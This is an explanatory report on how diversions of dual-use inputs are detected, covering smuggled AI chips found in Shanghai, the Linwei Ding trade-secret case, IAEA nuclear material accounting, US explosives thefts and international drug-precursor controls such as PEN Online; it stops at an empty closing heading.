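# Detecting diverted inputs, from chemicals and AI chips to model weights

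## What counts as detecting a diversion?

Diversion is the movement of an input from its authorised owner, place or use to an unauthorised one, by theft, false declaration or resale. Governments and companies watch for it in goods that have ordinary uses and a few very harmful ones. These goods include explosives, chemicals used to make illicit drugs and nerve agents, AI chips, made-to-order DNA, and the files that hold a trained AI model. Locks, licences and background checks stop some diversions, but for the rest, much depends on whether and how soon someone detects them.

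AI chips are processors built for the very large volumes of arithmetic that AI requires. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes model weights as billions of numerical parameters adjusted during training. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the finished model with suitable hardware and ordinary software. A precursor is a chemical that a chemist can turn into a drug, an explosive or a chemical weapon. Synthetic DNA is DNA that a manufacturer assembles to a sequence the customer supplies, without needing the organism the sequence comes from.

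In November 2026 Bloomberg reporters found a server rack's serial number in the papers for a Shanghai bank loan, where the borrower had listed the machine as collateral. The number matched an entry in a public warranty database for a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which exporters may not ship to China without a US licence (The Straits Times, *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*). Three days later the rack's Taiwanese manufacturer, Gigabyte, traced it to shipments it had made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 and said it did not know how the machine had got to Shanghai (The Straits Times, *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*).

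Between May 2022 and the spring of 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers to his personal cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The originals stayed on Google's servers, where his colleagues could still use them. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024, and a jury convicted him in January 2026.

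In August 2026 the judge threw out the seven counts of economic espionage against Ding because prosecutors had not shown that he knew his actions would benefit the Chinese government, but let the seven counts of trade-secret theft stand, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding*. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

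### Diversion, detection, tracing and interception

A diversion is detected when someone who would object to it, such as the owner, a regulator, the police or a newspaper, learns that it has happened, even if nobody knows who did it or where the input went. Evidence in The Straits Times suggests that some Chinese institutions that lent money against restricted servers knew what was coming into the country. Their knowledge doesn't count as detection, because a lender's private knowledge doesn't help anyone stop the diversion.

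Tracing is a separate job. It means working back from a recovered item or sample to its maker, batch, seller or last lawful owner, and it may get only part of the way. In the Shanghai case, the warranty database was enough to identify the manufacturer, Gigabyte, but finding the buyer required the company's own sales records. Gigabyte at first declined to tell reporters whom it had sold the rack to, citing company policy, and then announced the Malaysian sale itself. The public trail ends in Malaysia. The reporters started from a number on paper rather than a recovered object, and nobody has reported inspecting the rack.

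Either job can succeed without the other. Shanghai Kezhan, another company at the same data centre, listed 32 servers with H200 chips (an older Nvidia model, also restricted) in its loan documents. The model name had a Gigabyte prefix, but the documents included no serial numbers. An outsider can therefore see an apparent diversion but has very little to trace it with. Similarly, a storekeeper who counts 39 drums where the books show 40 knows of a loss but has nothing to work back from.

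In other cases, the traced item is the first sign that anything went wrong. The Straits Times reported that Gigabyte believed it had made further small shipments to the Malaysian customer after selling it the rack, which suggests that nothing on the selling side had raised concern. The questions about the customer came after the serial number turned up in Shanghai.

Interception is stopping an input before the unauthorised user can use it. Detection often comes too late for that. The Shanghai firms had already installed the rack and borrowed against it. There was more time to intercept Ding's copies, which were in an account on Google's own cloud service until December 2023, when he downloaded them to his personal computer less than two weeks before he resigned. Interception can also happen without detection. A wholesaler who refuses an order because a form is incomplete may stop a diversion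 without knowing it.

Nuclear inspectors define diversion more carefully than most, because they have to report whether a state is taking material from its civil reactors for bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines it in its safeguards glossary as the removal of nuclear material from peaceful activities for weapons "or for purposes unknown". Inspectors therefore don't have to prove that a state has a bomb programme, only that material has left peaceful use without explanation. The agency uses a separate term, misuse, for when a state uses a declared site in an undeclared way, for instance by irradiating undeclared uranium in an inspected reactor to make plutonium.

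Chips can be diverted without being moved. Gigabyte tells its customers that they may not rent out computing power to Chinese-backed entities. If a customer keeps a server in its Malaysian data hall but rents its computing power to such an entity, a hardware count would find nothing missing. The server still counts as diverted under the definition at the start of this section, because its use is unauthorised, but detecting the diversion requires evidence other than a hardware count.

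### Five kinds of signal

A diversion signal is any observable difference that diverting an input makes, but it leads to detection only if someone looks for it. For example, Kezhan described a server with Blackwell chips in loan documents in late 2025, and the press did not report it until about a year later.

The oldest signal of diversion is a shortfall in stock. Opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments, should equal the stock counted at the end of the period, and any gap needs to be explained. People who expect a count will try to hide the gap. Methods listed by the IAEA include borrowing nuclear material from another site during an inspection and replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies.

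A suspicious transaction record can reveal a diversion even when no stock is missing. In May 2025 Kezhan received an $11 million shipment, flown from Malaysia to Shanghai. The customs document described the goods as "storage chassis", the metal housing of a storage server, but gave the product code for computing servers. The price was $264,108 apiece, far too much for a housing and about right for a server with restricted Nvidia chips. A convincing false declaration is hard to write because the description, code, price and consignee must all agree, and a single mismatch can alert an analyst.

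An item can also carry a mark or a signature. A mark is something the maker adds on purpose, such as a serial number or a coded additive in an explosive. A signature is a pattern that the manufacturing process leaves unintentionally, such as the impurities in a batch of drugs. Both are better at showing where an item came from than at showing that it is missing, and neither is useful until someone has the item, a sample of it, or at least a document that records its number.

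Some inputs are used at a visible site. The operators of the Shanghai data centre, the Yangtze River Delta Project, filed construction plans that gave total computing power relative to energy input. Meeting those figures with chips from Huawei or other Chinese companies would be extremely difficult, according to The Straits Times. The plans were therefore circumstantial evidence of foreign chips, though nobody had seen one. They call for up to 800,000 servers, and it is unclear how much of this the operators have built.

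The last signal is recovery of the diverted item or something made from it. For example, police seize a drum of precursor or the drug made from it, an engineer opens a server and finds diverted chips, or a company notices that a rival's model behaves suspiciously like its own. Recovery can be strong evidence, but it tends to come late, after the input has reached the people who wanted it.

### What decides which signals exist

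Which of these signals a diversion can produce depends on whether taking the input deprives the owner of it, whether the taker can multiply it afterwards, and how much bulk, power or equipment its use requires.

A stock count helps detect a theft only if the owner no longer has what was taken. A stolen drum would be missing from the store. Ding's uploads removed nothing from Google's servers, so an auditor who checked every file there against a list would have found them all present.

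A trafficker who has used up a tonne of precursor needs another tonne, and each new purchase or theft is another chance for someone to notice. A person with one good copy of a file can make more and never needs to return to the source. Copying also makes recovery less effective, because seizing one copy may leave others elsewhere, while seizing a drum of precursor removes it from circulation.

Whether a diverted input can be seen at its destination depends on its bulk, its power use and the equipment involved. A rack of the kind found in Shanghai stands about two metres tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once claimed that such systems were too big to smuggle, but one reached Shanghai. A large input is easier to find, but its size helps little unless someone is looking at the right road or building.

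| Input | Does taking it deprive the owner? | Can the taker multiply it? | What does its use require? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Yes | No | Heavy servers, cooling and a large electricity supply |
| Precursors, chemical agents, explosives | Yes | No | A laboratory for precursors; much less for a finished explosive |
| Synthetic DNA | Yes, though the owner can reorder it | Yes, in a laboratory | A modest biological laboratory |
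| Model weights and data | No | Yes, at almost no cost | AI chips to run weights; an ordinary computer to read documents |

The rows for DNA and weights have the most in common, but they differ in equipment. Someone who has copied the weights of a large model still needs a supply of AI chips to run it at any scale, so a theft that left nothing missing at the source may show up later as demand for hardware and electricity.

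### Probability, rate, lag and false alarm

Claims about how well detection works use four measures. The first two are detection probability, which is the chance that a given check notices a diversion of a given size, and detection rate, which is the share of all diversions, or of all diverted quantity, that ever becomes known. Confusing these two produces some very optimistic figures.

Suppose a country has 5,000 warehouses that store a precursor, and in one year thieves take a 50-kilogram drum from each of 100 of them. Inspectors count the stock in 1,000 warehouses, including 20 of those robbed. A count reveals a missing drum half the time, so they find 10 thefts. If no other thefts come to light, the detection probability of a count is 50%, the detection rate is 10%, and the undetected share is 90%. If thieves also take ten tonnes from a warehouse that nobody inspected, the detection rate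 stays at about 10% by number of thefts but falls from 10% to about 3% by weight.

In practice, inspectors know about the 10 diversions they detected but can only estimate the 90 they missed, so they can only estimate the total, which is the denominator of the detection rate. They can measure a detection probability by testing the check, for example by removing a drum themselves and seeing whether the count comes up short.

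A detection probability also means little unless the size and pattern of the diversion are specified. The IAEA measures size in significant quantities. One significant quantity is the approximate amount of material with which a state might be able to make a bomb, set at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. An abrupt diversion takes that amount at once, while a protracted one takes it in small portions over an accounting period. An interim inventory check can detect an abrupt diversion. For a protracted one, the IAEA gives evaluating the whole material balance as an example of a suitable check. Its planners then set a target, such as the required probability of detecting the loss of one significant quantity within a given time.

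A thief who can copy what he steals is less likely to be detected, because he doesn't have to keep stealing. Suppose a check has a 10% chance of noticing each theft. A trafficker who must steal a drum of chemicals every month faces that check twelve times a year, so if the checks are independent, the chance that at least one theft is noticed is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. Someone who steals a file needs to succeed only once, so the chance stays at 10%.

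Detection lag is the time between a diversion and its discovery. For the Shanghai rack it is about a year at most, since Gigabyte shipped the machine in late 2025 and the diversion came at some unknown point after that. For Ding's first upload it is at most 22 months, from May 2022 to the charges of March 2024, and probably less, because Google or the FBI must have known before prosecutors could act. Lags can be measured only for diversions that have been discovered. The lags of hidden ones are still growing, so an average over known cases will make detection look faster than it is.

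How quickly a diversion must be detected depends on how soon the diverted goods can be used. For nuclear material, the IAEA plans around "detection time", an estimate of the time available for noticing a step towards a bomb before the state completes the path. It rests partly on how fast a state could turn the diverted material into weapon components, which the agency estimates at 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three months for the same materials in irradiated fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. A six-week lag in detection would be tolerable for low-enriched uranium but far too long for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal. AI chips need no conversion. A diverted rack is useful from the day someone plugs it in, and each day that passes before detection gives them another day of computing.

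The fourth measure is the false alarm, a report of a diversion where none took place. It is needed because an inspector could reach a detection probability of 100% by reporting a diversion in every case. In the 1970s the IAEA's safeguards advisers, known as SAGSI, included the false-alarm probability among the four numbers that inspectors needed, along with significant quantity, detection time and detection probability. They submitted values in 1977 as provisional planning guidelines, not requirements, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

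In the warehouse example, suppose that a count wrongly shows a missing drum in 5% of honest warehouses. The inspectors visited 980 honest warehouses, so they would raise 49 false alarms alongside their 10 real ones, and only about one alarm in six would point to a theft. If they required a second count before acting, and errors in the two counts were independent, they would raise only two or three false alarms but find 5 thefts instead of 10.

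## How do missing quantities show up in the books?

A storekeeper can count drums accurately, but weighing powder or gauging the liquid in a tank always introduces a small error. The books of a plant that handles material in bulk therefore almost never balance exactly, even if nobody has taken anything, and the inspector has to tell theft from measurement error. Nuclear safeguards have the most developed method for doing this, and it works for any material that people weigh rather than count.

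### Material unaccounted for

The IAEA writes a nuclear plant's stock balance as an equation, with measured amounts in place of counts:

MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the book inventory minus the measured inventory. The book inventory is the opening stock plus receipts minus shipments. If a store opens the period with 8,000 kg, receives 6,000 kg and ships 4,000 kg, its book inventory is 10,000 kg. If the operator then measures 9,940 kg, the MUF is 60 kg.

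The error can also be a surplus. In 2005 the books of the Tokai reprocessing plant in Japan showed 0.6 kg more plutonium than there should have been, according to *Japan's Plutonium Inventory for 2005* by CNIC, a Japanese anti-nuclear group.

Whether 60 kg is a lot depends on how accurately the operator can measure. Errors in weighing, sampling and chemical analysis combine into an uncertainty for the whole balance, which accountants express as a standard deviation, σ. The IAEA expects σ to be about 0.2% of the material at a uranium enrichment plant, 1% at a plutonium reprocessing plant and 25% in a waste store. If σ is 0.5% for the store in the example, that is 50 kg.

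### The smallest loss a balance can reveal

If nothing is missing, MUF follows a bell curve centered on zero and exceeds 1.645σ only 5% of the time. An inspector who accepts a 5% false-alarm probability therefore sets the alarm threshold at 1.645σ. For this store that is 82 kg, so the 60 kg gap raises no alarm.

If a thief has taken an amount L, MUF scatters around L instead. For MUF to clear the threshold 95% of the time, L must lie another 1.645σ above it:

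L = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

For the store, that is about 165 kg. A loss of 82 kg would raise the alarm half the time, and a loss of 60 kg about a third of the time. The IAEA generally wants fewer false alarms than this and gives 1% as a typical rate. That raises the smallest loss an inspector would find with 95% probability to about 4σ, or 200 kg.

A loss of 165 kg out of 10,000 kg is small in proportion, but if the store held plutonium, it would be about 20 significant quantities. Losing a single significant quantity, 8 kg, would trigger an alarm about 7% of the time, barely more often than losing nothing. With an uncertainty of 1%, 3.29σ reaches 8 kg once a plant handles about 240 kg of plutonium in a balance period. Above that amount, the balance alone can't give 95% assurance that a state hasn't taken enough for a bomb.

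Adding up the results of successive periods helps detect small, repeated thefts. Suppose a thief takes 50 kg from the store in each of ten periods. The chance of an alarm in any one period is 26%. The total loss is 500 kg, but independent errors partly cancel, so σ grows only to about 158 kg and a test on the total has a 94% chance of raising an alarm. However, if the scale at the gate overstates every delivery by 0.5%, the books show 30 kg per period that never arrived, and that error doesn't cancel. An inspector would see the missing total grow steadily in much the same way in both cases.

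Inspectors also can't detect a loss from a balance until it is closed. The IAEA therefore wants to be able to conclude both that nobody has diverted a significant quantity over the balance period (the quantity goal) and that nobody has taken that much at once during the year (the timeliness goal). The timeliness goal requires more frequent checks. The agency estimates that a state could turn plutonium oxide or nitrate into bomb components in one to three weeks, so a yearly balance would come too late. Between balances, inspectors use seals and surveillance equipment to watch for removals.

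### The gap at Tokai-mura

The Tokai plant, in the village of Tokai-mura, separated plutonium from spent reactor fuel. From 1977, it processed 1,003 tons of fuel and extracted 6.9 tons of plutonium, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003).

By the end of September 2002 the plant had a cumulative gap of 206 kg of plutonium, or about 26 significant quantities, which Japan's science ministry, MEXT, breaks down in *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003). The gap was a shipper/receiver difference rather than MUF. It was the amount of plutonium the power stations estimated they had sent, minus the amount the plant measured after dissolving the fuel. The power stations had calculated their figure with computer models of how the fuel burned, so part of the "missing" plutonium might never have existed.

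The ministry, the operator and the IAEA eventually explained 147 kg of it. Of that, 106 kg was in undissolved sludge that workers had washed off the plant's filters. The sludge had gone to the high-level waste tanks without passing through the tank where the operator measured incoming plutonium. Another 29 kg had decayed radioactively while the fuel waited, a loss the accountants did not allow for until 1994. The other 12 kg had stuck to the fuel's metal casing, where the operator found it using a neutron detector developed with Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States.

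That left 59 kg, about 0.9% of all the plutonium the plant had processed. The ministry judged this reasonable given the errors in the measurements and calculations. But 59 kg is more than seven significant quantities, and nobody can tell from the accounts whether it ever existed. The ministry and the IAEA based their confidence that no plutonium had been diverted partly on other evidence, including surveillance, inspections and checks of the plant's design.

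The IAEA had inspected the plant since 1977 but did not agree with Japan on random sampling of the liquid waste until 1996, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. The corrected accounts followed in April 2003, and MEXT acknowledged that the correction had taken too long.

An earlier gap at Tokai-mura had a simpler cause. In May 1994 officials confirmed that 70 kg (154 pounds) of plutonium had built up as dust inside 17 glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle it, according to *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994) in Nuclear Monitor, a campaign group's newsletter. Until someone measured the dust, a theft of 70 kg would have left the same gap in the books.

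### Counting items

Drums, sealed cans and boxes of detonators don't have this problem. Where a plant handles only discrete items, the IAEA expects MUF to be zero, and any other figure is a mistake or a loss that someone should investigate. The difficulty is the labour of counting. An inspector who can't check every item has to check a sample, and the chance of finding at least one gap is approximately

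P = 1 − (1 − n/N)^D

where N is the number of items on the list, n the number the inspector checks and D the number missing.

Suppose 50 of the 10,000 items on an inventory list are missing and an inspector checks 100 at random. Each missing item has a 99% chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all 50 are left out is about 0.99⁵⁰, or 60%, so the inspector has about a 40% chance of discovering that at least one is missing. The inspector must choose the sample from the list and then look for each item in the sample, because a sample taken from the shelves would never include a missing item.

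To plan an inspection, the IAEA turns the formula round:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here the inspector accepts a probability β of finding nothing. The agency commonly aims for a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%, which in this example means checking 45, 138 or 451 items.

Sampling works best against a thief who has to take many items. If plutonium comes in cans of 2 kg, he needs four cans for a significant quantity, and in a store of 100 cans an inspector must check 44 to have a 90% chance of detecting the theft. If he needs only one item out of 10,000, a sample of 100 has a 1% chance of detecting it. The same calculation applies when officials check on foreign buyers of AI chips, because servers are discrete items.

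### Thefts from explosives stores

In the United States, the owners of explosives are mainly responsible for noticing when any are missing. Owners with a federal licence must count their stock at least once a year, according to GAO's *Thefts of Explosives from State and Local Government Storage Facilities Are Few* (2005), an audit for Congress. Someone must also inspect each magazine (explosives store) at least every seven days. This inspection needn't be a count, but it must be enough to show whether anyone has broken in or removed anything.

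Anyone who discovers a theft or loss from their own explosives stock must report it within 24 hours to local authorities and to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), according to ATF's *U.S. Bomb Data Center*. The 24 hours start at discovery, so how soon a theft is reported depends on how the thief got in. GAO describes a theft in Texas in which criminals opened a magazine with a cutting torch, and one in Colorado in which someone had obtained the keys. A weekly inspection should reveal a cut-open magazine within days, but a theft with keys may leave no sign until the next count, which could be a year away.

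Licensees reported six thefts and 114 losses of explosives in 2025, according to ATF's *2025 Explosives Incident Report*. Reported losses fell 15% from the year before, and 87% of them involved commercial explosives. The usual reasons given for the losses were poor record-keeping or explosives that nobody could retrieve after a misfire. The owners recovered all the explosives in 12 of the 120 cases and some of them in one other. The figures count incidents rather than quantities, and they leave out the armed forces, which don't have to report to ATF.

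The 114 losses are harder to interpret than the six thefts. A loss is a missing quantity with no known thief, so a theft that left no trace would be recorded the same way as a clerical error. Most of the losses probably weren't thefts, but the figures can't show how many were.

The best breakdown of where explosives thefts occur is old. According to ESG, a US government study group on explosives, about 52% of thefts between 1978 and 1995 were from users who bought and used explosives within their own state, and so needed no federal licence or permit. In 1996 the figure was 35 of 79 thefts, or 44%. ATF had no power to inspect these users' magazines, and the group found that most thefts involved thieves breaking substandard locks on such magazines. Users who are not inspected may also be less likely to count their stock or report thefts, so their true share could be higher.

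A 2002 law extended licensing to most buyers of explosives, but state and local agencies, including police bomb squads, remained exempt. ATF recorded 205 thefts nationwide between January 2002 and February 2005, only nine of them from these agencies. GAO made its own inquiries and found five such agencies with a theft or loss, and one of the five incidents was missing from ATF's database. Five cases are too few to estimate a reporting rate, but ATF officials acknowledged that some agencies might not know the reporting rule applied to them.

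National totals can't reveal the theft of a few thousand pounds of explosives, so someone has to notice the loss at the magazine it came from. According to GAO, the 76 thefts reported between March and December 2003 involved about 6,700 pounds of high explosives and blasting agents. The United States used more than 5.5 billion pounds a year, so the stolen amount was roughly one part in a million of annual use.

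### False records, dummies and normal use

Copying a file leaves no shortfall, but a thief who removes a physical item has to hide the gap or hope that nobody looks. Replacing stolen items with dummies, one of the methods on the IAEA's list, defeats a count because the number of items is still right. An inspector has to both select a dummy and recognise it. If the inspector in the sampling example recognised only half the dummies selected, the chance of finding at least one of the 50 would fall from about 40% to 22%. Weighing items or measuring their radiation makes dummies easier to recognise, but takes longer than counting.

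In a bulk plant, an insider who knows the alarm threshold can stay well below it. If he takes 20 kg from the 10,000 kg store in one period, the chance of an alarm is about 11%, against 5% if he takes nothing. The IAEA calls this diversion into MUF (material unaccounted for). He can also falsify the plant's measurements so that the balance closes. Inspectors guard against this by taking their own samples and comparing the results with the operator's. This requires access that an ordinary warehouse owner may never grant.

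False paperwork can also hide missing drums. A storekeeper who steals one drum can balance his own books by recording a shipment of 40 as 41, but the customer's books will show 40. The IAEA matches each reported shipment against its receipt to catch such discrepancies. To pass this check, the storekeeper needs an accomplice who works for the customer, or a customer that keeps no books.

Normal use can hide a theft. A quarry worker can sign out 100 kg of explosives, fire 90 kg and keep the rest. The record shows 100 kg used, the stock in the magazine matches it, and the blast has destroyed any evidence that he fired less. Similarly, a thief at a chemical plant can record a stolen precursor as consumed in the process. To find such a theft, an inspector has to compare the recorded use with the work done. The IAEA does this at nuclear reactors by checking the accounts against operating records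 such as power output, which it can use to calculate how much nuclear material the reactor should have consumed and produced.

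## How are diverted drug precursors and other chemicals found?

In 2023 Indian authorities seized 3.96 million capsules bound for South Sudan. The capsules should have contained 120 mg each, or 475 kg in total, of pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that traffickers use to make methamphetamine. Chemists found no pseudoephedrine in the samples they tested. The authorities later arrested the manufacturer's director on charges of leaving the pseudoephedrine out and diverting it, according to INCB's *Precursors, Chemicals and Equipment Frequently Used in the Illicit Manufacture* (2025). The factory's records could still have shown all 475 kg as used.

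Officials look for diverted chemicals by checking sales and shipments while the goods are still in lawful hands, and by investigating backwards from seizures and illicit laboratories. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) is the UN body that monitors how governments carry out the drug treaties.

### A shipment from France to Libya

A 1988 UN convention against drug trafficking introduced rules on precursor diversion (INCB, 2026). By November 2024, 191 states had joined it, and its lists now cover 51 chemicals. Governments can use the convention to require advance notice of shipments of any listed chemical to their territory, and 122 have done so.

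The exporting government sends the warning through PEN Online (Pre-Export Notification Online), a web system that INCB launched in 2006, and enters the chemical, the quantity and the two companies. Officials in the importing country can then check whether the buyer has a genuine permit and whether the country needs that much. If they object before the deadline, the exporting government can hold the goods.

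In January 2024 the French authorities gave notice of a planned export of 500 kg each of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, both as raw material, to a company in Libya. Neither the exporter nor the importer seemed to have traded in these chemicals before, and suspicious shipments of pseudoephedrine had already gone to Libya from other countries. After INCB made inquiries, Libyan officials found that the import permit was forged and objected in PEN Online before the French deadline.

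By then the French authorities had released the goods, after receiving an earlier email, supposedly from an official at Libya's health ministry, confirming that the order was legitimate. The chemicals never reached Libya, which had no lawful need for either substance in raw form. There was no record of them leaving the EU, and INCB believes that someone diverted them inside it.

Officials detected the false order within the time allowed, and they would have intercepted the shipment if the French authorities had waited for an answer in PEN Online. The forger got round the system by sending an answer outside it.

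### What pre-export notices catch

Governments sent about 34,400 notices through PEN Online between November 2023 and November 2024. In 2025 they used it to monitor more than 34,000 planned shipments, according to Mishra's *UN drug alert stops shipment*. INCB's slides, *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug manufacturing* (2025), give a lower figure for 2024 of nearly 28,000 shipments, perhaps because INCB counted over a different period or left out exports that never went ahead.

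Officials have opened 85% of the roughly 500,000 notices sent since 2006, leaving about 75,000 unopened. Exporters can't infer anything from an importing country's silence about those shipments. INCB is particularly concerned about Africa, where some registered authorities don't open their notices regularly.

Importing countries objected to 8% of the notices in the year to November 2024, up from 5% the year before. Most of the roughly 2,750 objections were for administrative reasons, such as a problem with a permit, and governments released most of the shipments after finding no evidence of a crime. The number of objections is therefore a poor measure of attempted diversions. Some of the orders may have been real attempts that nobody investigated, which is why INCB urges governments to follow up any suspicious order even after stopping it.

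An unusual order can also be lawful. In the same year, governments gave notice of almost 30,000 litres of safrole, an oil that can be used to make ecstasy. That was more than 100 times the usual annual total, and nearly all of it was in one shipment to a country that had never been a major importer. INCB checked with the authorities concerned and confirmed that the trade was legitimate.

There is no reliable world total for the quantity stopped. Only nine governments told INCB about stopped shipments in 2023. India reported eight shipments, which together held more than two tons of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine. INCB also knows of shipments that governments stopped on evidence of diversion but never reported.

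The best-known success came in March 2025, when authorities used PEN Online to stop three tons of 1-boc-4-piperidone, a precursor of the synthetic opioid fentanyl. The shipment could have yielded an estimated 1.4 to 3.3 tons of fentanyl, according to the UN Information Service's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026), or 700 million to 1.6 billion doses by Mishra's conversion. Stopping it may have kept less than that off the market, because a buyer who loses one order can place another.

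The date of this case matters more than the number of doses, because the convention's controls had applied to this chemical only since December 2024. In 2023, when exporters had no treaty duty to give notice of shipments, US authorities seized 2.5 tons of it on the way to Mexico. Three months after the duty began, a notice led to a stopped shipment. This is good evidence that listing a chemical can help, but it is a single case, and the UN Information Service did not name the countries involved or say why officials became suspicious.

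PEN Online can only help with goods that someone declares under their real name. Smugglers sent ecstasy precursors through Germany declared as "non-dairy creamer" and "electronics", so no notice would have existed for those shipments. Sales between EU members don't count as international trade, so they need no notice. The convention also doesn't cover medicines that contain ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, though traffickers can recover the precursor from them.

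A Romanian company exploited this last gap by supplying a gang with medicines designed to make the precursor easy to recover. The gang made at least 4.7 tons of methamphetamine before police in four countries broke up the operation in 2023. Exporting countries use an importing country's estimate of its lawful need to judge whether an order is too large. Romania's estimate for raw ephedrine rose from one ton in 2021 to more than eight in 2022, then fell to zero after the arrests. INCB thinks the company's own demand may have caused the rise, in which case its orders would not have looked unusual against the estimate.

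### Comparing what both sides declare

The Chemical Weapons Convention also relies on two governments reporting the same trade, but for most chemicals they report it afterwards. They report to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty. For chemicals on Schedule 1, the strictest list, which includes nerve agents, both governments must notify the OPCW before a transfer. Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals with more industrial uses, such as phosgene, which armies used as a poison gas in the First World War and manufacturers now use to make plastics. For these, each government declares its total imports and exports once a year, broken down by country.

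The OPCW can then compare one country's declared exports with the other's declared imports. Suppose one government declares that it exported 500 tons of a chemical to a neighbour, and the neighbour declares importing 420 tons. A ship that left in December and docked in January could explain 60 tons of the gap, because the two governments would count its cargo in different years. The other 20 tons might be in a mixture that the exporter's rules cover but the importer's rules treat as too dilute to declare. Customs codes, small traders who don't report, and goods that pass through a third country can also cause gaps.

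These things happen far more often in ordinary trade than diversion does, so most mismatches are almost certainly innocent, for the same reason that most alarms in the warehouse example were false. A mismatch is a reason to ask both governments for their records. A match is only weak reassurance, because the figures would still match if the chemical was stolen after the importing country recorded its arrival.

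Annual declarations are also slow. They are due 90 days after the end of the year, so a gap in a January shipment could take almost 15 months to appear. Comparing declarations would have revealed the missing French shipment, as a ton of exports with no matching imports, but only the following spring. In PEN Online, Libya objected before the deadline for release.

### Reports from sellers

When a chemical is diverted within one country, there may be no second government to compare figures with, and the seller is often best placed to notice. The 1988 convention calls for manufacturers, traders and shops to report suspicious orders for drug precursors to the authorities. The EU has a more detailed rule for chemicals that can be used to make explosives, including ordinary products such as hydrogen peroxide and fertiliser.

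Under Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, shops, wholesalers and online marketplaces must report a suspicious transaction, or an attempted one, within 24 hours of judging it suspicious. The signs listed in the regulation include a customer who cannot explain what the product is for, wants an unusual quantity or combination, refuses to show identification, or insists on paying a large sum in cash. A seller can refuse the sale but must still report the attempt, so that police hear about a buyer who might try another shop.

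Sellers and professional users must also report significant thefts and disappearances within 24 hours of discovering them. As with American explosives stores, a firm that never counts its stock may never discover a loss, and so may never have to report it.

The number of reports is hard to interpret because it rises both when more people try to buy chemicals for bombs and when shops train their staff better. Buyers can also easily avoid suspicion by giving a plausible story and asking for an ordinary amount, or by spreading their purchases over several shops that don't share information.

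### Working back from a seizure

Police and customs officers often learn of a diversion only when they find the chemical. They can share what they find through the Precursors Incident Communication System (PICS), which INCB launched in 2012. By November 2024, PICS had more than 700 active users in 130 countries and territories. In the preceding year they had entered more than 500 incidents, over 230 of them at airports and postal or parcel depots and more than 85 in illicit laboratories. A company name or method of concealment that turns up in two countries can link cases that each police force would otherwise treat as isolated.

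INCB calls tracing a seized chemical "backtracking". In India, investigators followed up a case involving 50 kg of pseudoephedrine that traffickers planned to send to Australia and New Zealand. They arrested three people and found that about 3,500 kg had gone out in 45 shipments over the previous three years. Those shipments were probably beyond recovery by then, but the investigators could identify the people responsible.

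Backtracking can also show that no diversion took place. In 2023, Dutch authorities seized two tons of ephedrine at Rotterdam in a consignment labelled as talcum powder. Laboratory analysis indicated that it came from the ephedra plant, not a pharmaceutical factory. This fitted its route from Afghanistan through Pakistan.

Sometimes the authorities learn of a theft before they find the chemicals. In August 2024 thieves in the Netherlands took a tank container with 27,000 litres of acetic anhydride, which heroin makers need and industry uses in huge quantities. That was more than governments worldwide reported seizing in all of 2023. INCB issued an alert, and the authorities later recovered 15,000 litres alongside solvents, but nobody could establish which drug the thieves or their customers meant to make.

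Many seizures yield no further leads because no one follows them up. Investigators very rarely trace the equipment they find in illicit laboratories back to its supplier, according to INCB's *Supporting Governments' efforts to prevent chemicals and equipment from being diverted*. PICS also depends on governments choosing to use it. In the first ten months of 2024 they entered only one seizure of a fentanyl precursor, from the Netherlands, despite wide media coverage of smuggling to North America.

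### How much of what police seize came from lawful trade?

No one can give a single percentage. For 2023, 63 governments reported seizures of listed chemicals to INCB, but only 33 supplied any information on how the chemicals had been diverted or how the drugs were made. PICS is meant for sharing leads, but even there the origin was available for only a quarter of the 20 incidents involving the main ecstasy precursor in the first ten months of 2024. What is known differs greatly from one chemical to another.

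| Chemical and the drug it helps make | Reported seizures, 2023 | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Potassium permanganate (cocaine) | More than 148 tons | Mostly the country of seizure |
| Acetic anhydride (heroin) | 23,695 litres | Mostly domestic trade, in known diversions |
| Ephedrine and pseudoephedrine (methamphetamine) | More than 15 tons | Afghan plants, medicines and diverted raw material |
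| ANPP (fentanyl) | More than 580 kg | Unclear; possibly unregistered dealers |
| 3,4-MDP-2-P ethyl glycidate (ecstasy) | More than 42 tons | Made for traffickers; China, where the origin is known |

Potassium permanganate probably has the strongest link to lawful trade. Factories and water-treatment plants use it, illicit manufacture is limited, and the seized material seems to come from the country where police find it. The ecstasy precursor at the bottom of the table had no known lawful use, so it had no lawful owner or market to be diverted from.

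The source of seized ANPP is less clear. Governments gave notice of 2 grams of it in international trade in the year to November 2024, all for laboratory purposes, while police in Mexico and the United States seized more than 580 kg in 2023. INCB suggests that suppliers who never registered with the authorities may be selling it on a grey market. If so, these sales went ahead without the notices they required.

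### Has diversion from lawful trade really fallen?

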